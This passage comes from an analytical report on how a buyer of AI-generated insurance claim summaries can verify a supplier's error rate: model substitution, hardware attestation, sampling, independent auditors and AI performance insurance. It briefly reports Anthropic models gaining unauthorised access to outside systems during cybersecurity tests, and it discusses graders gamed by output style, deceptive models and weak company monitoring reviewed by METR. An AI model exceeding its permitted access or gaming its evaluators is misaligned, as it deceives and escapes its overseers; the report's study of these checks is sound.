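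Partial substitution is the bigger worry. If the insurer's supplier sends a random fifth of the files to the cheaper model, the error rate rises only to 2.6%, but the increase costs the insurer $24,000 a month.

Newer methods address this problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses a reference service to build a statistical fingerprint of each model, then compares the reseller's answers with that fingerprint. The test is designed to detect full substitution and to estimate what share of requests a reseller has diverted, and it was tried on 16 models from 10 families. However, *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against reading too much into a pass, because an equality test covers only the questions the auditor asked.

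Most of these methods need a trusted copy of the model to compare against. A reseller's customer can use the developer's own service, but a customer of the developer has no other copy to use. The insurer could save the answers from its trial and compare later answers with them, which would reveal a change but not whether the supplier served the promised model during the trial. A supplier can also run the right model but cut its reasoning short. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a reference copy.

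#### Proof from the hardware

A supplier that wants to prove which model it runs can use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware calculates a short code (a hash) from the software and the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and signs it. The customer compares this hash with the one in the contract, and the two will not match if even one weight has changed.

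Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on a small Llama model running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request it fell by about 15%, but the first figure matters more to a busy supplier. If throughput on large models fell by the same 2.9%, the promised model would cost the insurer's supplier about $900 a month more to run. That is small compared with the $120,000 a month the insurer would lose from a full switch. The largest models run on many chips, so their overhead could be quite different.

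Customers can't impose this check, because the supplier has to install the right hardware and let somebody confirm which hash belongs to the promised model, without necessarily publishing the model. Customers also have to trust the chip manufacturer. The signature has to cover each of the insurer's requests, because a supplier could otherwise show a genuine certificate for one machine and send most of the files to another.

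#### Fixed versions and notice of changes

A contract can also require the supplier to keep serving one dated version of the model, a practice known as version pinning. A name such as "GPT-6 Astra" isn't precise enough if the supplier can update the model without renaming it. The clause should cover the weights, the compression, the reasoning effort and any hidden instructions the supplier adds. It makes a secret change a breach even if the error rate stays below the limit, but it doesn't prove that the supplier complies.

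Pinning can't last forever, because suppliers retire old models and the new ones are often better. The insurer needs notice of a change and a period in which both versions are available. Before relying on the new version, it could run that version in shadow mode, have experts check a few hundred of its summaries and recalibrate any AI grader. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives customers five business days to terminate after a harmful update, which would be very little time for these checks.

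#### When quality falls by accident

None of these protections covers every decline in quality. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had made some of its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Checking a hash of the model's weights would not have revealed such a fault, because the weights can be correct while the software around them is faulty.

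A missing setting can be just as harmful. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled the company. The scores tripled once its testers switched on the features that retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. A customer who mistakenly leaves them off could blame the supplier for a fault in the customer's own system. For both kinds of accident, the insurer needs a record of the settings as well as a measured error rate.

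### Public benchmarks, secret tests and live samples

The insurer can measure reliability with a public benchmark, a secret set of test files, or a blind sample of live traffic, meaning summaries it picks at random after the supplier delivers them. These methods differ in what the insurer and the supplier can each still corrupt.

| | Public benchmark | Secret test set | Blind live sample |
|---|---|---|---|
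| Test answers get into the training data | Likely | Possible once the supplier has seen the files | Very unlikely with new files |
| Supplier reports the best of many attempts | Yes | Only if it may retry | No |
| Supplier uses a special setup | Yes | Only if it runs the test itself | No |
| Supplier serves a better model to the test | Yes | If it recognises the files | No |
| Outputs exploit the grader's weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
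| Buyer makes the inputs harder | No | If the buyer chooses them | Yes |

A blind live sample is the best basis for payment because the supplier cannot know which of the 100,000 summaries the insurer will check. To be safe, it has to treat every file as a test. This works only if the supplier cannot identify the test files before it summarizes them. If the insurer marks those files when it sends them, or sends them from a separate account, the supplier can use a better model for those files alone.

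A supplier that knows how the grader works can still manipulate the results on the live sample by adapting the model's style to the grader. For example, it could make the model omit specific statements that a grader often flags, even if claims handlers need them. This is the same problem as the teacher's, and random sampling doesn't solve it. The insurer can make such manipulation harder by changing graders from time to time and having experts look for faults that the usual checklist leaves out.

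If the error rate rises on a secret test set, the cause is probably the model or its setup, because the files stay the same. A rise in the live sample could also come from harder files. Somebody other than the supplier has to hold the test set, and its files should look like ordinary claims. Each use shows the files to the supplier, so the insurer should replace some of them regularly.

Comparing results from the secret files and live traffic also helps to expose special treatment. Suppose the supplier recognises the secret files and gives them to the promised model, while the cheaper model handles everything else. The error rate would be 2% on the secret files and 5% on live traffic. To compare them, the insurer would first have to weight the two sets to the same mix of short and long files. It would then need about 460 checks of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or roughly two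 and a half months of live checks at 190 a month.

Public benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to try, because their scores cost little to obtain and cover many suppliers. But almost every way of producing a misleading score works on them, so no payment should depend on those scores.

### Gaming by the buyer

An insurer that can withhold part of the fee after a bad month also has a reason to cheat. It could summarise the easy files with a cheaper tool and send the supplier only the difficult ones, which may be sensible business but raises the supplier's error rate. Weighting the results to the mix of short and long files in the contract removes part of this effect, but it doesn't help if the insurer picks the hardest files of each length, stops rescanning blurred pages or writes worse instructions.

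The supplier can reduce this risk by listing more types of file in the contract, setting a minimum standard for scans and fixing the instructions. It could also insist on receiving all the claims from certain offices, so that the insurer can't choose them one by one. Each condition makes the contract more expensive to write and gives the parties something else to argue about.

Disputing good summaries is even easier. If the insurer's reviewers reject one correct summary in a hundred, an honest supplier's counted error rate rises from 2% to about 3%, and its chance of passing the 190-check test falls from 91% to about 66%. With $26,600 at stake, that drop is worth about $6,600 a month to the insurer. The reviewers may do this without lying, simply by resolving doubtful cases in their employer's favour.

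The parties could test the reviewers by mixing in some summaries known to be faulty and some known to be faultless, without telling the reviewers which they are. A reviewer who rejects many of the faultless ones is too strict, and one who passes the faulty ones is too lenient. Charging the loser of a dispute for the second opinion would also discourage weak challenges, though the fee has to be low enough that a small customer can afford to challenge a genuine error.

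The parties could instead agree that the forfeited stake goes to someone else, such as a charity. The supplier would still lose $26,600 after a bad month, but the insurer would gain nothing from a false complaint. But the insurer would also have less reason to make a genuine complaint, and the two sides could collude. After a genuine failure, the supplier could offer the insurer $10,000 to report a pass, and both would be better off. The arrangement therefore works only if neither side controls the result.

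## What an outside verifier must be able to do

The insurer and its supplier can each gain by distorting the measured error rate, so a third party has to measure it. For 100,000 summaries a month, a careful measurement would cost about $5,600, or 11% of the bill. The insurer can afford that, since switching to the cheaper model would cost it $120,000 a month. Making sure that the verifier reports what it finds is harder. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on how auditors are chosen and paid.

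As of late 2026, most organisations that assess AI companies study safety risks or company procedures, so the insurer could not learn the error rate in its own use of AI from their reports.

### From 100,000 summaries to one figure

At the end of each month, the verifier draws 190 summaries at random, finds out which model wrote each one, and has experts compare them with the claim files. It also tests the experts, reports an error rate with its margin of error, and keeps the evidence in case of a dispute. Each step costs money or requires access to something that one side may prefer to keep private.

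| Step | What the verifier needs | Likely objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the sample | A complete list of the month's requests | The list reveals business information | List only reference numbers, times and hashes |
| Confirm the model | A signed record for each sampled summary | The model is a trade secret | The record contains a hash of the weights, not the weights |
| Grade the summaries | 190 claim files and their summaries | The files contain medical histories | Reviewers work on the insurer's system and take no copies |
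| Test the graders | Summaries with known faults | It costs extra | About 40 a month will expose a careless reviewer |
| Report the rate | All the grades and the sampling plan | A bad result could leak | Only the two parties receive the report |
| Keep records | Files, summaries and grades as they were | Stored medical data could leak | The insurer stores the files, and the verifier keeps hashes that would reveal any change |

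A random sample is unreliable if the list it is drawn from is incomplete, and a supplier can omit records by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The insurer should therefore keep its own log of every request, and the verifier should check it against the supplier's log before drawing the sample.

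The verifier should draw the sample after the supplier has delivered the summaries. The parties can agree on a program that picks 190 summaries from a starting number, and take that number from something nobody can know in advance, such as the first lottery result of the next month. Anyone can then rerun the program and get the same sample, so the verifier cannot keep drawing samples until it gets one it likes.

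To confirm which model wrote a summary, the verifier can use the hardware signatures described earlier or, eventually, a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a supplier commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead is 70 to 95 times the normal work of running the model. If costs rose in proportion, proving all the insurer's summaries would cost at least $2.1 million a month, but proving only the 190 sampled ones would cost $4,000 to $5,400. The supplier would have to commit to every output at delivery and produce the proofs after the sample is drawn. The contract could count a sampled summary without a valid proof as an error. Hardware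 signatures would cover every summary for about $900 a month.

A reviewer grading a summary should read the claim file and list the facts that matter before looking at the summary, which makes omissions easier to notice. The reviewer should not know which model wrote the summary or how many errors the month's sample already contains. The reviewer also should not see the model's explanation of its work, because in the data-extraction study by Irons and colleagues, explanations made people less likely to detect errors. The insurer can remove names and addresses from the files to protect claimants, but not dates or diagnoses, because the reviewer has to check those.

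The report should give the number of errors and the range of error rates consistent with that number. If the reviewers find four errors in one month's 190 summaries, the estimated rate is 2.1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.6% to 5.3%. After a year with 46 errors in 2,280 summaries, the range narrows to between 1.5% and 2.7%. Without the range, somebody might treat one month's 2.1% as proof that the supplier had exceeded a promised limit of 2%.

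### What it would cost

The estimate below uses the $10 expert check from earlier and assumes that the verifier needs two days of staff time a month at $1,000 a day.

| Monthly item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Experts read 190 summaries | $1,900 |
| Another expert rereads 38 of them, plus about 4 that the first expert rejected | $420 |
| Experts read 40 summaries with known answers | $400 |
| Staff draw the sample, check the logs and write the report | $2,000 |
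| Supplier signs every summary in hardware | $900 |
| Total | $5,620 |

Testing the definition of an error in a trial reading before signing would add a one-time cost of $6,000 if two experts each read 300 summaries. Verification still costs far less than the $100,000 a month that the two sides together gain from the better model, net of its extra computing cost.

A firm that buys 1,000 summaries a month gains only $1,000 from the better model, yet it needs almost as many checks. Without the hardware item, its verification would cost about $4,700. At least five such firms would have to share a verifier for the gains to cover the cost. Their files would also have to be similar enough for one error rate to apply to all of them. An industry association might be able to organise this.

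### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more truthful. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

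The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings, which the researchers call backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

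Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks on plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings of particulates in chimney gases were just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and backchecks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while backchecks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably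 because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts support one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. The regulator also had the unusual and helpful power to close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas the insurer's contract has to rely on the $26,600 stake.

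Credit ratings offer weaker evidence about the same conflict, because nobody assigned the raters at random. Borrowers often pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required payment in advance, which makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after a bad rating.

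Having the insurer pay the verifier instead would not make the verifier neutral, because the insurer keeps the stake when the supplier fails. The insurer and the supplier should therefore pay a flat fee into a joint fund and pick the verifier at random from a list they both accept. Neither should be able to remove a verifier from the list after a result it dislikes. The fee must also cover the work. If reading 190 summaries costs $1,900, an offer to verify them for $500 would be suspicious.

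Backchecks need a change to work for AI errors. A backchecker learns something from every pollution reading, but most summaries are correct, so a verifier can be right most of the time by passing everything unread. Suppose a second firm rereads 38 of the 190 summaries. If the true error rate is 2%, there is a 46% chance that those 38 contain no errors, in which case such a verifier would look perfect. The second firm should therefore also slip summaries it already knows to be faulty or sound into the verifier's queue, perhaps 20 of each.

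### Can another AI model do the reading?

An AI grader could read all 100,000 summaries, which no human verifier could do at a reasonable price. But its false flags make it a poor way to measure a 2% error rate, as the earlier sections showed. It may also make the same mistakes as the model it is checking, or as another AI grader used for a second opinion.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. Fiedler's Gemma grader struggled with another Gemma model's answers in biology but not in mathematics, which suggests that belonging to the same model family does not reliably predict shared errors.

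Suppose two AI graders each miss 20% of the wrong summaries, and the verifier looks at any summary that either of them flags. If m is the share that each grader misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Missed errors out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 176 |
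| 0.6 | 13.6% | 272 |
| 1 | 20% | 400 |

The second grader finds 320 of the 400 errors that the first one missed if their misses are independent, but only 128 if the misses have a correlation of 0.6. It also adds its own false flags. Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem. If the verifier averages the scores of n graders whose errors have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. At a correlation of 0.6, ten graders are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 1.7.

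Correlated errors between the grader and the supplier's model are worse, because they can hide a breach. Suppose the verifier's AI grader catches 80% of the errors that people inserted into summaries to test it, but only 50% of the supplier's real errors, because both models tend to misread the same handwriting. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of correct summaries and the true error rate is 5%, it will flag about 5.4% of all summaries. The standard correction, using the 80% figure, gives an estimated error rate of 3.1%.

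To avoid this, the verifier has to test the grader on real errors by the promised model, which are expensive to collect. At an error rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 5,000 summaries to find 100 errors, at a cost of $50,000. The monthly samples would supply about 46 errors a year at no extra cost. If the model changed, the verifier would have to start collecting again.

#### Scoring graders against each other

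Economists have studied peer prediction, a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one. A person or model earns a higher score if its answer helps predict what others will answer. The idea is that people who have looked carefully at the same thing will have something in common to report, while guesses don't help predict each other.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely grader B is to give its actual answer, first without seeing grader A's answer and then after seeing it. A's score is

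log(probability of B's answer given A's answer) − log(probability of B's answer)

Suppose half the summaries in a batch are wrong, and two honest graders, A and B, each judge 80% correctly and make their mistakes independently. Before seeing A's verdict, the predictor puts the chance that B says "wrong" at 50%. If A says "wrong", that chance rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A's score is calculated without using the right answer. A gets ln(0.68 / 0.50) = 0.31 when B agrees and ln(0.32 / 0.50) = −0.45 when B disagrees, for an average of about 0.07. If A guessed at random while the predictor still assumed 80% accuracy, B would agree only half the time and A's average would be about −0.07.

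In theory, if all participants start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, the method ensures that none can gain by lying while the others are honest, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this approximately holds when beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and predictors and both groups are representative of the same population.

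The experiments tested the method on questions from 85 subject areas, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had become less truthful through malicious training. Training it on peer prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap widened.

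These results are impressive, given that the judge is weaker than the model it judges. For the insurer, the main danger is a mistake that all the graders share. If they all misread a handwritten 1 in a date as a 7, the misreading predicts their verdicts very well, and a grader that read the date correctly might score lower for disagreeing. The guarantee covers only the honest reporting of each model's beliefs, and those beliefs may be false.

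The scores also rank the participants without giving an error rate. So does the method in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), in which each model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. A verifier could use such methods to notice when a grader has become careless between expert checks, but not to determine whether the supplier made errors in 2% or 5% of summaries.

### What METR could and could not see

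METR's recent work is the best illustration of how limited access restricts what an outside evaluator can conclude, although METR assesses whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm rather than how often they get a summary wrong.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of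 the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even this limited access was useful, because the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and saw evidence that the public did not. But someone working only from a company's report cannot find what the company has overlooked, such as the missing transcripts in the cybersecurity case. An insurer's verifier would have the same problem if the supplier sent it a monthly report with 190 graded summaries. It could check the arithmetic and some of the grades, but not whether the supplier had left out the worst summaries.

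Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the October review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still mislead readers even if a company leaves every published review intact, because readers cannot tell how many reviews it blocked. A supplier with a veto over monthly error reports could allow 11 good reports and block the bad one.

METR had much wider access, including extensive non-public data, for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could freely share its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted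 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings.

That is a reasonable compromise for a public report, but a contract needs something stronger, because an arbitrator will want to see the evidence behind the verifier's figure if the supplier disputes a failed month. The supplier should agree in advance that the verifier may show that evidence to the arbitrator in confidence.

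*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The October review shows that these ties did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. But the Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, so an insurer should not rely on a verifier's good character if it can arrange better incentives.

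### Certifying a process or measuring a rate

A certificate usually shows that a company follows certain procedures or has passed certain tests. A supplier could test every update, control access to its systems and keep good logs while serving the insurer either the 2% model or the 5% one.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, combines an audit with technical tests. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard, says an auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to make it misbehave. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* says these tests take place every quarter. AIUC-1 auditors get deeper access than the reviewers had for METR's October review, but the vendor chooses which product to certify and which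 accredited auditor to use.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If an agent passed that many tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts would probably be below about 0.05%. That would be good evidence about attacks like those tested, but the prompts are not a random sample of any customer's requests. For example, an agent could resist every attack and still leave an old back injury out of one claim summary in 20.

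A certificate for the measurement process would be more useful to the insurer. An auditor could certify that the logs are complete, the sample is random and the graders work blind. An error rate measured by the supplier's own staff would then be much easier to believe. The insurer would still need some backchecks, because the certificate only covers how the staff worked when the auditor visited.

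Proposals for auditing the leading AI developers call for more access to companies' private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The lowest level resembles the external evaluations that AI companies already allow, according to Fortune (2026). The proposal covers safety and security, including for models that a company uses only internally. A buyer could similarly specify the verifier's level of access in the contract, instead of just requiring an "independent audit".

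Brundage also founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. The Decoder reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which is the firm behind AIUC-1, and employees of leading AI companies. The AI Underwriting Company would benefit from a larger market for audits, though the donations don't show that AVERI's proposals are biased.

Governments have begun to encourage outside checks too. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges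 are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit these auditors. It is the right question, and the backchecks in Gujarat are one tested answer.

A registry could help the insurer find a verifier if it lists people who can read claim files as well as people who can inspect a company's safety procedures. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for the insurer, because an expert compares a summary with a claim file in the same way no matter which model wrote the summary.

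## Guarantees and insurance already on sale

A verifier can show the insurer that its supplier has missed the promised error rate, but someone must also compensate the insurer. Some AI companies now offer refunds or charge only for successful work, and some insurance companies cover losses from poor AI performance. These offers work best where errors become apparent without checking, as when a house sells for less than a model predicted. They help much less when the insurer is buying claim-file summaries, because most errors in them go unnoticed.

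### What a warranty reveals about the seller

Buyers can infer something about a product's quality from its warranty, because a warranty costs a seller more if its product often fails. Michael Spence made this argument in 1977 for buyers who misjudge how often products fail. Sanford Grossman added in 1981 that if failures are easy to prove, buyers should assume that a seller who refuses a full warranty has a product of the lowest quality, since a seller with a good product would gain by offering one.

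A warranty that paid $40 for every wrong summary would, as calculated earlier, cost the supplier $0.80 per summary with the promised model and $2.00 with the cheaper one, so it would lose $1.20 by switching to save $0.20. But if only a share φ of errors leads to a paid claim, the warranty deters a switch only if

φ × $1.20 > $0.20

so the buyer has to claim for more than one error in six. If it claims for one in 20, the warranty costs an honest supplier 4 cents per summary and a dishonest one 10 cents, which leaves the dishonest one 14 cents ahead. Both can then advertise the same generous promise. The harder the errors are to notice, the more lavish the warranty a bad seller can afford. A stake based on a sampled error rate avoids this problem, but most offers on the market work differently.

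### Paying for each resolved conversation

Customer service has the clearest examples of payment by result. Fin, formerly Intercom, sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone. Salesforce agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

Under Fin's published terms, a business pays $0.99 for each "outcome", which is either a resolution or a planned handover to staff. Fin counts a resolution if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours after the agent's last answer is enough to count as a resolution. Fin still charges if a customer leaves in frustration, unless the agent noticed the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Fin cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help.

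A customer who believes a wrong answer and never returns therefore counts as a success. Suppose 1,000 policyholders ask an insurer's agent what their policies cover. The agent answers 550 correctly, wrongly tells 100 that flood damage is covered, and passes 350 to staff because they ask for a person. The 100 believe the answer and don't return, so the insurer pays for 650 resolutions, including $99 for the wrong answers. If the agent had said it didn't know and passed those 100 to staff too, Fin would have earned $99 less. The terms reward a confident guess over a handover, though they don't show that Fin has built its agent to guess.

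Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter test. For its basic messaging agents, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has a language model check the conversation before charging. For its advanced messaging agents, the default window closes two hours after the first message. The model can spot an irrelevant reply or an annoyed customer from the text of the conversation, but it can't tell from that text alone that the policy excludes floods. Zendesk also runs the check itself and earns money when a conversation passes.

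There is little independent evidence on how well such agents work. NewtonX (2026) surveyed 2,000 consumers for Ada, which sells a competing service, and found that AI alone had resolved the issue for 24%. Qualtrics, which sells tools for measuring customer experience, reports in *The future of customer service* (2026) that customer service had the highest failure rate of any use of AI in its consumer trends research. Neither survey measured Fin's agent in particular. The results are a reason to doubt that silence means success, but they don't show how often that assumption is wrong.

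Payment by result is spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. They report that Intercom expected each resolution it sold for $0.99 to cost it $1.21 at first. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) favours contracts that reward results over charging by the token or a flat subscription, but warns that evaluating results is noisy and costly, and often relies on AI itself.

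#### Money back, or a million dollars

Intercom also offers two guarantees for Fin. One, described in its *Fin Guarantee* (2025), lets a new customer that has used the agent in at least 250 paid conversations cancel within 90 days and recover its Fin fees, up to $1 million. The customer doesn't have to prove any errors, which would usually be hard. But a customer that hasn't noticed the errors has no reason to ask for a refund, and the refund covers only fees, not losses the errors caused. Intercom promises "no questions asked" but reserves the right to reject requests made in bad faith and to withdraw the offer at any time.

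The other guarantee is closer to an error-rate guarantee. Fin says it will pay $1 million to a customer in its "success program" whose resolution rate stays below 65%. Only businesses in North America or Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month qualify. At that volume, a 65% rate would bring in about $161,000 a month, so the payment equals roughly six months of fees. However, if the programme counts resolutions the way Fin bills for them, the agent in the flood example meets the 65% threshold exactly, although it answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

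Fini (2025), a smaller rival with a similar name, offers a guarantee to new customers that handle at least a million support tickets a year. If it misses agreed performance benchmarks, they can cancel and pay nothing for the first 90 days. Such limits make sense for the seller, since a large customer produces enough conversations to measure, but they exclude small firms.

### Insurance against a missed target

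Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes cover for suppliers that have guaranteed their models' accuracy to customers, for companies that want protection against losses from their own use of AI, and for lawsuits over matters such as discrimination. According to the document, any type of model is insurable, including generative AI.

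To set a premium, Munich Re examines how the developer built and monitors the model, then uses past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. Emerj's *Creating insurance policies for AI applications* explains that the guaranteed threshold depends on how much the model's score varies. Suppose a fraud detector catches 98.6% of fraud in an average month, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A 98% target is two standard deviations below that average, so the detector should fall short in about 2% of months if its results follow a bell curve. A higher target would appeal more to customers, but insuring it would cost more.

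Munich Re's cover can pay out for every error or only when the error rate crosses a threshold, whatever the cause, according to Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*. Nobody therefore has to argue over whether the model or the files changed. Berger says the losses Munich Re has seen came from chance or changes in the data, never from developers' mistakes.

Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, offers up to €15 million of cover with Munich Re for promises about an AI model's performance. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives three examples of insurable promises: valuing a property to within 10% of its sale price, finding 95% of defects and catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic requires past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and the same kind of data determines whether the policy pays out.

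A property valuation can eventually be checked against a sale price, but most claim-file summaries never get a comparable check. This affects the premium more than one might expect. Suppose an underwriter (the company carrying the risk) agrees to pay the buyer $40 for each wrong summary beyond 2.5% of the month's total, and a bad update raises the error rate from 2% to 5% in one month out of 50. If it became known exactly which summaries were wrong, the underwriter would pay $100,000 in the bad month and nothing in the others, or $2,000 a month on average.

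The underwriter has to estimate the error rate from only 190 checks a month. An honest supplier's sample contains five or more errors in a third of months, which puts the estimated rate above 2.5%. These false alarms, caused by chance variation in the sample, would alone cost about $8,700 a month, or roughly four-fifths of the premium. Settling once a year on all 2,280 checks would cut that cost to less than $300 a month. But one bad month raises the year's average error rate only to 2.25%, so the policy would pay nothing for the event it was meant to cover.

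Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells AI cover on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The cover pays out when a model's accuracy declines, but not for a single mistake. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. Switching to the cheaper model would lower the accuracy of the buyer's summaries from 98% to 95%. That fall is much smaller than the one in the example, but it would cost the buyer $120,000 a month.

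According to Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*, Armilla independently evaluates models to decide what to insure. That is better than relying on the supplier's figures. But the insurer also judges whether performance has fallen far enough to pay a claim, and it has a financial stake in that decision. A buyer should ask for an outside verifier to make it instead.

### New policies and new exclusions

Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, launched in November 2026, has a much wider trigger. It covers losses and claims from an "AI Incident", which can mean an inaccurate output, a drifting model or an agent that acts without approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). In one of Cowbell's scenarios, a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates and the clients face penalties. Cowbell looks at how well a business monitors its AI tools, how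 much authority the tools have and who governs them. It doesn't set a promised error rate, so the policy helps only after somebody has noticed a loss and traced it to the AI tool. The penalties reveal the error in the tax example, but an omitted back injury only makes a payment larger, which may not alert anyone to the mistake.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up with $10 million in funding, combines monitoring with insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), the company checks each of an agent's decisions against the customer's rules, blocks those that break them, and measures the risk again whenever the model, tools or data change. It then insures the remaining risk. Measuring again after every change is an improvement on an annual certificate. Checking rules would stop an unapproved payment, but it can't catch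 a summary that leaves out a fact without breaking a rule.

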